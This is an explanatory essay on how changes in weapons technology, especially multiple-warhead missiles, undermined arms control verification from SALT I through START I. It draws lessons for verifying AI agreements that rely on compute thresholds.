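# Arms control verification regimes overtaken by changes in weapons technology, and what they imply for AI verification

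## What a treaty limits, what monitors can see, and how the two come apart

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit, reduce or give up particular weapons or military activities. The parties are often rivals and want some way to check on one another, so negotiators prefer to limit things that the other side can observe. For example, a treaty meant to restrain nuclear missiles may count launch silos rather than warheads, because satellites can photograph silos but not warheads.

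A treaty limit that monitors can check works until the weapons change. In 1972, SALT I (named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) froze the number of US and Soviet missile launchers just as single missiles were beginning to carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs). Bans on nuclear test explosions left weapons laboratories free to maintain their warheads by other means, as the United States did through its stockpile stewardship programme. The three schedules of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which list the chemicals subject to declaration and inspection, did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2019. Proposals for verifying AI agreements rely mainly on counting chips and computation, and they face the same difficulty.

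### The danger, the counted unit and the judgment

Every arms control treaty is meant to reduce some danger. For American and Soviet negotiators, it was above all a surprise attack that would destroy one side's missiles before that side could fire them. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of the Cold War treaties as an assured ability to retaliate, together with limits on arms racing that might erode it. Treaties set numerical limits on things that can be counted, such as launchers, bombers or test explosions (where the limit may be zero), because they can't set one on the danger of surprise attack itself.

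Monitoring means collecting information about what a treaty party is doing. Verification means judging from that information whether the party is complying. Different people do the two jobs, though the words are often used interchangeably. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, describes how sensors and inspectors collect data, analysts sort it and compare sources, and political leaders then decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it creates an unacceptable risk. Woolf calls this evaluation essentially political. When a treaty goes to the Senate, the Secretary of State signs the formal assessment of verification that accompanies it, while the intelligence agencies write the assessment of monitoring (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

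No independent body judges compliance with arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that each government reached its own conclusion about the other's compliance and took its complaints to a joint commission, which could negotiate but not rule on them. Some multilateral treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, do have an independent body with its own inspectors.

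No monitoring system catches everything, so a government also has to decide how confident it must be of detecting violations. That level of confidence is called adequate verification. The American test in the 1970s was whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, a standard that later administrations disputed. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, writing in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), used a simple calculation to show why imperfect detection might be adequate. A secret new missile has to go through development, testing, production and deployment. If monitors have only an even chance of noticing each stage, the chance that they miss all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent.

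The calculation treats the four chances of detection as independent, which overstates the overall chance, because a state that is good at hiding one stage is probably good at hiding the next. A more basic limit is that the calculation applies only to forbidden programmes. If the treaty permits the change that creates the danger, the other side can make it openly, and even certain detection does not help.

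Whether a weapons system violates a treaty can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward, so this one plainly violated it. Yet Podvig and Woolf judge that the radar was unsuitable for directing missile interceptors and could not have contributed meaningfully to the defence of Soviet territory. MIRVs, by contrast, greatly increased what a missile force could do without violating the launcher freeze.

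### Satellites first, inspectors later

The phrase "national technical means" refers to the satellites, radars and other sensors of its own that a state uses to monitor a treaty without entering the other side's territory. The phrase was deliberately vague because neither superpower publicly discussed its spy satellites. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can find out. Under Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the half of SALT I that dealt with offensive missiles, each side relies on these means and promises not to interfere with the other's or impede them through deliberate concealment.

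The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes what American satellites could see. The first successful CORONA mission, in August 1960, photographed Soviet territory and dropped its film back to Earth. Its pictures showed buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks but gave few technical details. From 1963, GAMBIT satellites took much closer pictures of a few chosen sites. By 1968, American analysts were confident enough to state without qualification that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the past year. They reasoned that CORONA would have photographed any new ones.

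*The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a paper by a RAND Corporation analyst, described the ability of national technical means to tell a MIRVed missile from a similar one with a single warhead as "nonexistent". During flight tests, the United States could use radar to watch a missile release its warheads and listening posts to pick up its telemetry, the data it radioed to the ground. These observations showed how many warheads a type of missile could carry, but not how many were on a particular missile in its silo. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982) pointed out that there was no sure way to determine that number short of physical inspection.

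On-site inspection is a visit by inspectors to the inspected party's facilities. UNIDIR's handbook distinguishes several kinds, including routine inspections, which follow a schedule the host knows in advance; short-notice inspections, which leave the host little time to hide anything; and challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion that someone has broken the treaty. Hosts keep some protection through managed access, which allows them to cover equipment unrelated to the treaty or switch off certain computers while inspectors are present.

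Inspection was not an option for most of the Cold War. The Soviet Union usually treated it as an excuse for espionage and, Perry recounts, refused to consider it further in 1970. By then some American specialists had been arguing for five years that satellites alone could verify a limit on launchers. Perry also doubted that the Americans would have gone through with inspections once they pictured Soviet officers moving from silo to silo and looking under the nose cones. That changed with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which allowed inspectors to visit missile bases and to be stationed permanently outside one missile assembly plant in each country. Under the START treaty of 1991, inspectors could arrive at short notice and check that a deployed missile carried no more warheads than declared.

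Until then, treaties had to set limits on large objects that stayed put or took a long time to build. Missile silos suited this very well because both their construction and their removal are hard to hide. The removal procedures Lowenthal describes included blowing up the silo and filling it with dirt. He thought SALT I limited launchers partly because of what monitors could and could not do.

Besides being visible, missiles, submarines and bombers were sensible things to count because the negotiators were worried about a surprise first strike, and Mayhew and colleagues point out that a warhead in a storage bunker cannot take part in one. The number of launchers was a fair measure of that danger as long as each launcher had one missile and each missile had one warhead. Perry criticized the 1972 arrangements for drawing on monitoring experience from the late 1960s and applying to weapons of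 the mid-1960s. American confidence in them rested partly on the assumption that weapons technology would not change.

### Units and what each unit can do

A simple relation expresses the problem:

*capability = counted units × capability per unit*

"Capability" here means whatever makes the weapons dangerous, such as the number of targets a missile force can strike. A treaty that limits the number of units also limits total capability, but only while the capability of each unit is stable. If the number of units is frozen and each unit becomes twice as capable, total capability doubles and every party remains in compliance.

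A state with 1,000 single-warhead missiles can strike 1,000 targets. If it replaces every missile with a new model that carries three warheads and fits the same silo, it can strike 3,000 targets, while satellites still correctly count 1,000 silos. To bring the number of targets back to about 1,000, a treaty that limits launchers would have to cut the force to 333 missiles, and someone would first have to establish that each missile carries three warheads.

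In 1982, by Lowenthal's figures, the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles carrying a reported three warheads each, or 1,650 in all. It had tested the same missile with seven, which would have brought the total to 3,850, and nothing visible from orbit would have shown the difference. The number of warheads per missile can therefore be unknown as well as unstable.

A treaty might also limit the range of cruise missiles, but Perry reports that adding 15 or 20 centimetres of fuselage, filled with fuel, could extend a missile's range from 650 miles to 1,300 nautical miles.

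The formula is a simplification. Three small warheads are not equivalent to three large ones, and accuracy matters a great deal against a hardened silo but little against a city, so capability per unit depends on which danger one has in mind. The formula also omits whatever the treaty does not count, which could be added to the product as an extra term. Several treaties ran into trouble because of what they did not count.

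### How the link breaks

Growth inside the unit, the case just described, has the most direct counterpart in AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines a rule covering any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to build an equally risky model, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering the systems it was written for.

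An outright ban is safe from this kind of growth, since zero units multiplied by anything is still zero. Bans are also easier to monitor than limits, because a single sighting proves a violation. But a permitted activity can replace the banned one. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Woolf notes that this was partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a wider ban would need. Testing continued underground. Later bans covered more kinds of explosion, and laboratory work took over some of the functions of test explosions.

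A treaty that works from a list has a different weakness, because someone can invent an item that is not on it. UNIDIR's handbook explains that the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not track every chemical that might serve as a weapon, so they sorted the most likely ones into schedules and set a level of verification for each schedule. Routine declarations and inspections do not cover an unlisted poison, even though the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose.

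Finally, the monitor may no longer be able to see the unit that the treaty limits. A missile that travels by ordinary road or rail is much harder to count than a silo, and Perry thought a carefully masked deployment might go unnoticed. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem before 1991. Its inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear material in declared facilities, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside them. Baker counts repeated failures of this kind under the older inspection system and no known major failure under the stronger one that followed. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is a more unusual example because it limited deployed strategic warheads without defining which warheads counted. Each side declared a total using its own definition, and neither could confirm the other's.

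Better sensors and more inspectors can restore monitors' ability to see what a treaty limits. They cannot by themselves solve the problem when each permitted unit becomes more capable, because the monitors are already counting correctly and the treaty text has to change. But they can let negotiators choose a better unit for the next treaty, as inspections did when START began limiting warheads.

### The treaties, 1963 to 2026

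The bilateral nuclear treaties have expired. Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the United States and Russia have no agreed limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that in late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday". Except for the last entry, the years below are when the treaties were signed or opened for signature.

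- 1963: The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- 1968: The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.
- 1972: The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limits American and Soviet missile defences; the United States withdraws in 2002.
- 1972: The Interim Agreement, the other half of SALT I, freezes missile launchers for five years.
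- 1974: The Threshold Test Ban Treaty caps the size of American and Soviet underground tests.
- 1979: SALT II sets limits on launchers of MIRVed missiles but never enters into force.
- 1987: The INF Treaty bans ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres; it collapses in 2019.
- 1991: START I limits each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules; it expires in 2009.
- 1993: START II would cut warheads further but never enters into force.
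- 1993: The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and sets up international inspections.
- 1996: The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions; it has not entered into force.
- 2002: The Moscow Treaty limits each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads.
- 2010: New START lowers that limit to 1,550 and restores inspections.
- 2026: New START expires in February with nothing to replace it.

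## Why SALT I counted launchers and left out multiple warheads

The United States began flight-testing missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) in August 1968. By the time the SALT I talks opened in Helsinki fifteen months later, American officials were already arguing over whether to ban them. Yet the agreement that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 froze launchers and put no limit on warheads. One reason is that monitors could not count the warheads on a missile in its silo. But for a short time they could have checked a ban on testing MIRVs, as several American agencies pointed out.

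### How one missile threatens several silos

The first intercontinental missiles carried one warhead each. By the early 1960s engineers could fit several, at first in a cluster that fell together on a single target (a multiple reentry vehicle, or MRV). MIRVs came next. *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1969) compares a MIRV to a "space bus". After the main rocket stages burn out, a small manoeuvring stage carries the warheads onward. It releases one on a path towards the first target, adjusts its speed and direction, releases the next, and continues until it is empty.

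The Pentagon's stated reason for building MIRVs was Soviet missile defence. John Foster, its research director, told the subcommittee that the warhead on a Soviet interceptor could destroy several incoming objects with one burst, so the United States had to spread its own warheads further apart. Lyndon Johnson authorized the programme in January 1965 partly because MIRVs were also a cost-effective way to add firepower, according to Kieninger (2016) in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history based on American archives.

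The objection to MIRVs concerned what they could do to the other side's silos. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, traces it to a group of scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, who as early as 1962 worked out how many enemy missiles each attacking missile could destroy:

*exchange ratio = warheads per missile × probability that one warhead destroys a silo*

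Suppose a warhead has an even chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. A missile with one warhead then destroys half a silo on average, so an attacker uses up two missiles for every one it eliminates and ends up weaker than before. A missile with three warheads, each aimed at a different silo, destroys 1.5 silos on average, and one with eight destroys 4. Once this average passes 1, the side that shoots first gains. Both sides know this, so in a crisis each has a reason to launch before its own missiles are lost.

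American officials were thinking in particular of the very large Soviet SS-9 missile. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) predicted that the Soviet Union could fit each SS-9 with eight warheads by 1978. According to a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, 400 SS-9s could therefore fire 3,200 accurate warheads at the Minuteman force.

At the time the United States had 1,054 land-based missiles, nearly all of them Minutemen. If each SS-9 carried one warhead with a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo, 400 SS-9s would destroy 200 silos, and could destroy no more than 400 even if every warhead succeeded. With 3,200 warheads, the attacker could send three to every silo. Each silo would then have a 12.5 percent chance of surviving (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), which would leave about 130 American missiles.

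The even odds are only an illustration, and official estimates were less drastic. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for June 1969, ACDA's director, Gerard Smith, estimated that 79 percent of American land-based missiles would survive a first strike in 1978 under his proposed freeze, and 44 percent with no agreement. One colleague thought the lower figure could fall further, and another thought missile defences could keep it from falling. The Soviet Union never deployed the SS-9 with MIRVs, but it did put them on the missiles that followed.

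### What outsiders could see, and until when

A long-range missile test is hard to hide. According to Potter, who draws on studies by Ted Greenwood, the United States tracked Soviet missiles in flight by radar and also had ships and aircraft near the area where the warheads came down. Observers there would notice if several warheads arrived.

Observers could not tell how many warheads a missile carried while it sat in its silo. Herbert Scoville, a former senior CIA official, told a Senate subcommittee that even an inspector standing beside the missile would have to look inside the reentry vehicle or X-ray it at close range, and would have to arrive before the hosts could swap the contents. He doubted that either government would accept such inspections.

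In practice, therefore, each side could check a ban on testing MIRVs but not a ban on deploying them. A testing ban could also prevent deployment, since no military would want to rely on a complicated weapon it had never flown. But the ban has to come early, because once a state has tested its MIRVs enough to trust them, it can stop testing and install them out of sight without violating the ban. The House subcommittee called this moment the "point of no return", because the other side would then have to assume that deployment was under way and react to it.

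Kissinger set up a panel in June 1969 to work out what a ban would require. Its members came from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and ACDA. Perez (1969), in *Memorandum From Frank Perez of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, summarized the results for him that July. To leave little room for cheating, the two sides would have to stop testing:

- all multiple reentry vehicles, including the simpler clusters
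- reentry vehicles that manoeuvre, and manoeuvring stages that work after the main rocket has burned out
- mechanisms for dispensing several reentry vehicles
- devices that help warheads penetrate defences inside the atmosphere

Warhead clusters had to be on the list because, as Greenwood also pointed out, a system built to spread its warheads widely could release them close together during a test and look like the older kind.

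Perez added some non-essential measures that would make monitoring easier. The parties could test only on agreed ranges and at times announced in advance, and could promise to keep transmitting telemetry. They could also stop launching several payloads into orbit on one rocket, since a space programme might serve as cover for developing the dispenser. If the Soviet Union finished developing a MIRV before a ban took effect, Perez saw "little prospect" of finding out how many deployed missiles carried it without highly intrusive inspections.

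Some witnesses before the House subcommittee thought that a country determined to cheat could get around even a test ban. The Soviet Union might fire only one of a MIRV's warheads, launch from deep in its interior where American sensors saw less, or hide the separation in a cloud of metal strips that confuse radar. The subcommittee therefore concluded that a permanent ban would need side agreements on how each country conducted its launches. At the June meeting, Kissinger asked whether one or two illegal tests would be acceptable if a state needed 45 to develop a system. Nobody answered him, but his question suggests that a test ban can be fairly robust, because a state that has to run dozens of forbidden tests gives monitors many chances to catch it.

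How long this period lasted depended on which country was doing the checking. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of MIRVs on Minuteman missiles and had scheduled 21 more over the following year. In October the House subcommittee still found no firm evidence that either country had reached the point of no return. By March 1970 that had changed on the American side. Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum, judged that the United States could give up further tests and still deploy MIRVs that would get through Soviet defences. His department thought Soviet testing had not gone nearly so far, though the Pentagon disagreed.

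The Americans could therefore still verify a Soviet promise, while the Soviets could no longer verify an American one from test data alone. Spiers recognized that Moscow might reject a ban that kept it from catching up. He called this a problem of negotiability rather than verification, "at least so far as we are concerned". The House subcommittee had thought that America's open society, with its press and congressional hearings, would reassure Soviet leaders that there was no secret deployment. Perez agreed that the United States could hardly deploy MIRVs in secret, but thought it might be very difficult to convince the Soviets that American MIRVs were not already accurate enough to destroy silos.

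### From "Stop Where We Are" to the offers of April 1970

In May 1969 Gerard Smith, who was to lead the American delegation, circulated a proposal called "Stop Where We Are". It would have frozen the number of missile launchers on both sides, barred MIRVs and mobile land-based missiles, and held missile defences at their existing levels. He warned that if negotiators left some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

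R. Jack Smith of the CIA told the June review meeting that this option was the easiest to verify because it was so comprehensive. When a treaty forbids all new missiles, any new construction or unusual test is suspicious, whereas under a partial ban analysts have to work out whether the missile they are looking at is permitted. Laurence Lynn of Kissinger's staff objected that the United States, with its own programmes stopped, would worry about every ambiguous Soviet move and could not respond without breaking the agreement itself. A sweeping ban does lead a government to demand more certainty, even though it also makes violations easier to spot.

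The Joint Chiefs objected on principle to banning MIRVs or their tests. Their representative, General Royal Allison, said a ban would mean controlling technology, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable. Smith answered that controlling technology was what arms control was about and gave the Limited Test Ban Treaty as an example. If the Chiefs were right, he argued, agreements would only move the arms race elsewhere and might make it more expensive.

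Nixon sided with the Chiefs. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from the same month, he dismissed Smith's plan as "a gimmick" that might be useful as propaganda. He asked General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether a one-year halt in testing would bother him. Wheeler said it would, because the United States could not yet be satisfied with its own MIRVs. When Nixon asked why they mattered, Wheeler cited the number of targets they could hit and the good accuracy expected of the new Minuteman III. Foster's testimony to Congress a few weeks later instead described MIRVs as meant for penetrating defences in a retaliatory strike, which does not require high accuracy.

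Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, rejected Smith's full package. But he wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird* that a mutual pause in MRV and MIRV testing during the talks could be useful, because it would restrain Soviet programmes and keep a later ban possible. By September, Kieninger reports, Laird had turned against a ban. Nixon forbade Smith to present "Stop Where We Are" to the Soviets, and neither delegation brought up MIRVs at the exploratory talks in Helsinki that November and December.

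When formal negotiations began in Vienna in April 1970, each side offered a ban on multiple warheads, but the terms Kieninger reports were badly mismatched.

| | Flight testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American offer | banned | allowed | banned | required |
| Soviet offer | allowed | banned | banned | none |

Each government proposed a ban on multiple warheads (MIRVs) that allowed the stage it still needed. The Americans, who had nearly finished testing, proposed a test ban. This would have stopped the Soviets well behind them, while American factories could keep building and storing MIRVs for the day the agreement ended. The Soviets wanted to keep testing until they caught up, so they offered to ban production and deployment instead, which American satellites could not verify.

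Neither side changed its position, and in mid-1970 the United States deployed its first operational MIRVs. That December the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a group of senior outsiders under John McCloy, made another attempt to secure a ban. McCloy wrote to Nixon that new SS-9 tests looked like the start of a true Soviet MIRV programme and that the last chance to prevent one was "rapidly slipping away". His committee had concluded that inspections would add very little to American confidence in a ban, and it pointed out that the United States had never offered a ban without them.

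McCloy proposed a temporary standstill. The Soviets would stop flight-testing, the Americans would make some commitment about deployment, and the two governments would use the time to explore a permanent ban. The committee believed that monitoring could still provide adequate assurance if the Soviets stopped testing before their warheads became more accurate. Kissinger (1970) replied on 24 December that he doubted the Soviets were serious about their own proposal. He wrote that their negotiators had been "extremely coy" when the Americans probed them on it.

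### What the Interim Agreement froze

The five-year Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones such as the SS-9. Article IV otherwise allowed them to modernize and replace their missiles, so a three-warhead missile could replace a single-warhead one. The agreement did not cover bombers.

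The agreement's text gives no number for land-based launchers. The American figure was 1,054. For the Soviet Union, Kieninger gives 1,607, while Potter's figures, from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, show 1,618 in 1975. American officials also generally used 1,618. A protocol did set numbers for submarines. Each side could exceed its starting level, up to a fixed ceiling, if it retired an older launcher for each new one.

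| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling with replacements | 710 | 950 |
| Missile warheads, by an American count of June 1972 | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |

The warhead totals come from a letter in which Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, explained the agreement to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Critics were asking why the United States had accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, and Haig answered that American missiles carried more warheads.

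A launcher freeze suited Washington well. The American land-based force had stood at 1,054 launchers since 1967, and nobody planned to enlarge it, while the Soviet force had grown from 224 in 1965 to 1,527 in 1972. The agreement stopped growth in launcher numbers, where the Soviets were ahead, but still allowed both sides to deploy MIRVs, where the Americans led. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that it had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he was certain that the United States had a significant advantage. So the American side, at least, left MIRVs out deliberately.

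The advantage did not last. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Spiers had warned in 1970 that the largest Soviet missile could lift seven times as much as a Minuteman, so MIRVs would favour the Americans early in the decade and the Soviets later. He expected that, without limits, the Soviets would have up to 4,600 missile warheads by the end of the 1970s and the Americans more than 7,000 by 1976.

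Estimates of warhead numbers in about 1980 depend on the counting method, but most that include bomber weapons range from 9,000 to 11,000 for the United States and from 6,000 to 7,500 for the Soviet Union. The number of land-based launchers had barely changed.

### Who or what prevented a ban

Kieninger blames the White House for the omission. In his account, Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs to regain some of the nuclear superiority the United States had lost, but Congress was pressing for a ban. They therefore proposed a ban that required on-site inspections, to make sure the Soviets would refuse.

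Much of the record fits this. In October 1969 Nixon described MIRVs as the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line". The State Department, ACDA, McCloy's committee and Kissinger's scientific advisers all believed that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. The inspections would also have added little to a ban on flight tests, which sensors could already observe. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two defended sites, which removed most of the official case for MIRVs, but deployment still went ahead.

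Kieninger infers this motive, however. He quotes no document in which Nixon or Kissinger says that he demanded inspections to sink the ban. Nixon's one recorded remark on the subject at the June 1969 meeting suggests a slightly different motive, which was to gain a bargaining chip. He wanted to raise on-site inspection and, "if you give it away get something for it". But he never gave up on-site inspection in exchange for a MIRV ban, even when McCloy's committee told him that inspection was worth little, so the effect on the ban was the same.

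Kissinger's explanations changed over time. In 1970 he pointed to Soviet indifference. Before the Moscow summit, his office expected critics to complain that the agreements did nothing about future offensive threats (*Special SALT Briefing Notes*, 1972). By April 1973 he had changed his mind about MIRVs, warning Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that unlimited Soviet MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. In his memoirs he compared the White House meeting before the April 1970 offers to a Kabuki play, in which every department used the same facts and complicated technical arguments to reach a different conclusion.

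The following month he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, although the United States had already deployed its own. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger privately admitted that the American position was so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it.

His complaint about the Soviets in 1970 has some force. They never offered to ban testing, and the ban they did offer would have let them finish developing the weapon. Kieninger concedes that nobody knows whether they would have accepted "Stop Where We Are". The Americans never asked. The best time to ask was in 1969, when neither country had finished testing and each could still have monitored the other's tests. Advances in technology made that opportunity brief, but it was Nixon who decided not to take it.

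Potter doubted two assumptions behind this debate. The first was that MIRVs were as destabilizing as the exchange ratio implied. The ratio covers only silo-based missiles attacking each other, and by 1969 the United States kept almost 30 percent of its strategic launchers on submarines, which an attacker could not find and destroy in one strike. The surviving silo missiles would also have MIRVs. If the 130 or so American missiles left in the earlier example carried three warheads each, they could strike about 390 targets without any submarine firing. Potter even thought that MIRVs on submarines made deterrence more stable, because they increased the number of warheads sure to survive an attack.

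He granted that the Soviets had better grounds for fear. In 1969 about three-quarters of their launchers were land-based missiles and fewer than 15 percent were on submarines. Those submarines were also more exposed to American anti-submarine forces than American submarines were to Soviet ones. His argument weakens the claim that MIRVs made a first strike attractive. It is less effective against the complaint that the launcher freeze failed to restrain the arms race, since warhead numbers multiplied whether or not either side could have won a war with them.

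Potter also disputed the belief that it was too late for a ban once the missiles were in their silos. Militaries keep testing missiles after deploying them, to find faults that come with age. The US Air Force had launched an average of 43 Titan II and Minuteman missiles a year since 1961, and told the Senate that a cut to between five and ten a year would seriously reduce its confidence in them. Potter proposed banning all test flights of land-based missiles with MIRVs. Each side could monitor such a ban from outside the other's territory, and he expected that commanders would in time replace weapons they could no longer test.

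The idea is clever, but it would have worked slowly. Nobody knew how many tests a force needed or how long confidence would last without them, and Potter acknowledged that a country aiming at cities could tolerate a large loss of accuracy. In the meantime, monitors still would not have known how many warheads were in each silo. SALT II's negotiators dealt with that uncertainty by counting every missile of a type as MIRVed once its owner had tested one with MIRVs.

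## How later treaties counted warheads and provided for new weapons

SALT I had left the number of warheads per missile open, and three later treaties closed the gap in stages.

| Treaty | What it counted | Where the number of warheads came from |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | launchers | no limit on warheads |
| SALT II (1979) | launchers, with ceilings for MIRVed types | the most that a type had carried in flight tests |
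| START I (1991) | warheads attributed to each type of missile | an agreed figure for each type |
| New START (2010) | warheads mounted on each missile | the owner's declaration, missile by missile |

The counts became more accurate over time, but each government had to show the other more of its forces.

### Type rules in SALT II

SALT II still had no inspectors, so it relied on flight tests, which each side could observe. The treaty (1979, Federation of American Scientists copy) defines a MIRVed missile as one of a type that has flown with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on their way down through the atmosphere. A type that has also flown with a single warhead still counts as MIRVed. Once a country has tested a launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counts as MIRVed too. This type rule treats every missile or launcher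 as having the greatest capability that its type has shown in tests.

The Soviet RS-18, for instance, had flown with six reentry vehicles, but some RS-18s carried only one warhead. Suppose the Soviet Union had 100 of them in silos, 60 with six warheads and 40 with one. SALT II would count all 100 as MIRVed. A cautious American analyst would assume 600 warheads, although the force carried 400.

Because of this overcounting, nobody had to look inside a silo. The rule also gave the owner no reason to lie about how many warheads a missile carried, because the actual number did not affect the count. The disadvantage for the owner was that each single-warhead RS-18 used up one of the country's permitted MIRVed launchers.

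According to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each side could have a combined total of up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. No more than 1,200 of these could be launchers of MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 of those launchers could be on land.

SALT II also froze the number of reentry vehicles on each existing type of land-based missile at the most it had carried in tests. The limits for the three MIRVed Soviet types were four, six and ten. The United States promised to test and deploy the Minuteman III with no more than three, although it had earlier tested the missile with seven. Unlike SALT I, the treaty therefore limited both the number of units and the capability of each unit. These limits were loose enough that the Soviet Union could have had 6,152 warheads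 on land-based missiles alone, if it had filled its 820 places with 308 of its heaviest missiles at ten warheads each and 512 RS-18s at six.

SALT II closed a loophole in the testing rule by counting each manoeuvre to release a warhead as a release, even if no warhead left the missile. Otherwise, a missile could perform the manoeuvres for releasing ten warheads but release only six, which would let its designers practise for ten. Some launchers were also hard to tell apart. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, silos for single-warhead missiles stood near very similar silos for MIRVed ones, so the parties agreed to count every silo in both areas as MIRVed.

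A limit on new missile types also needs a definition of a type, or a country can call a new missile an old one. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones in its number of stages or kind of propellant, or by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, any decoys and the equipment that aims and releases them.

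The definition soon caused a dispute. The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its one new type and then tested another missile, the SS-25, which it described as a modernized SS-13 from the 1960s. The Reagan administration judged that the SS-25's throw-weight was more than 5 percent greater than the SS-13's and called the new missile a violation. The Soviet Union rejected the calculation. By then SALT II had no legal force, because President Carter had asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments had said they would observe its limits anyway, and the United States did so until 1986.

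### Telemetry and START I's answer

The two sides could have settled the argument over the SS-25 more easily with good test data, but the Soviet Union was encrypting much of its telemetry. Rules on new missile types depend on each side being able to observe the other's tests. The United States had also lost its listening posts in northern Iran in the 1979 revolution, just as SALT II was being finished.

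As a compromise, SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry, except "whenever such denial impedes verification" of the treaty. The text did not say which data were needed for verification. When the Americans complained, Soviet officials could ask them to name the signals they needed, but a precise answer would have revealed how much American intelligence could intercept and understand. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating this provision, and the two sides never settled the matter.

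START I reversed the presumption by requiring a country to broadcast all the measurements it made aboard a missile during a flight test, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the US government's commentary. The country could not encrypt or jam the broadcasts, or beam them so narrowly that only its own stations could receive them. The treaty allowed exceptions in up to eleven tests a year, and only for data from the front section, which includes the reentry vehicles.

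The testing country also had to hand over recordings within 50 days. It had to explain how to decode the data and supply a record of the missile's acceleration, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*. Acceleration equals thrust divided by mass. If a stage and its load weigh 1,000 kilograms and the stage releases a 100-kilogram warhead, the same thrust gives the remaining 900 kilograms about 11 percent more acceleration. An analyst can therefore use the record to help count the releases and estimate how much the missile can carry.

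### START I's attributed warheads

START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. According to the American commentary, a "warhead" in this treaty was a unit of account rather than a physical object. The parties agreed how many warheads each existing type of missile would count as, then multiplied that figure by the number of missiles deployed. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, counted as ten. In 1990 the Soviet Union had 308 of them, or 3,080 warheads, and the treaty cut this to 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads.

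New types of missile needed a different rule, since no agreed number existed for them. They counted at the most reentry vehicles they had carried in tests, but a country might deliberately test a large missile with only a few. START I therefore set a minimum for most designs:

*minimum number of warheads = 40 percent of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down*

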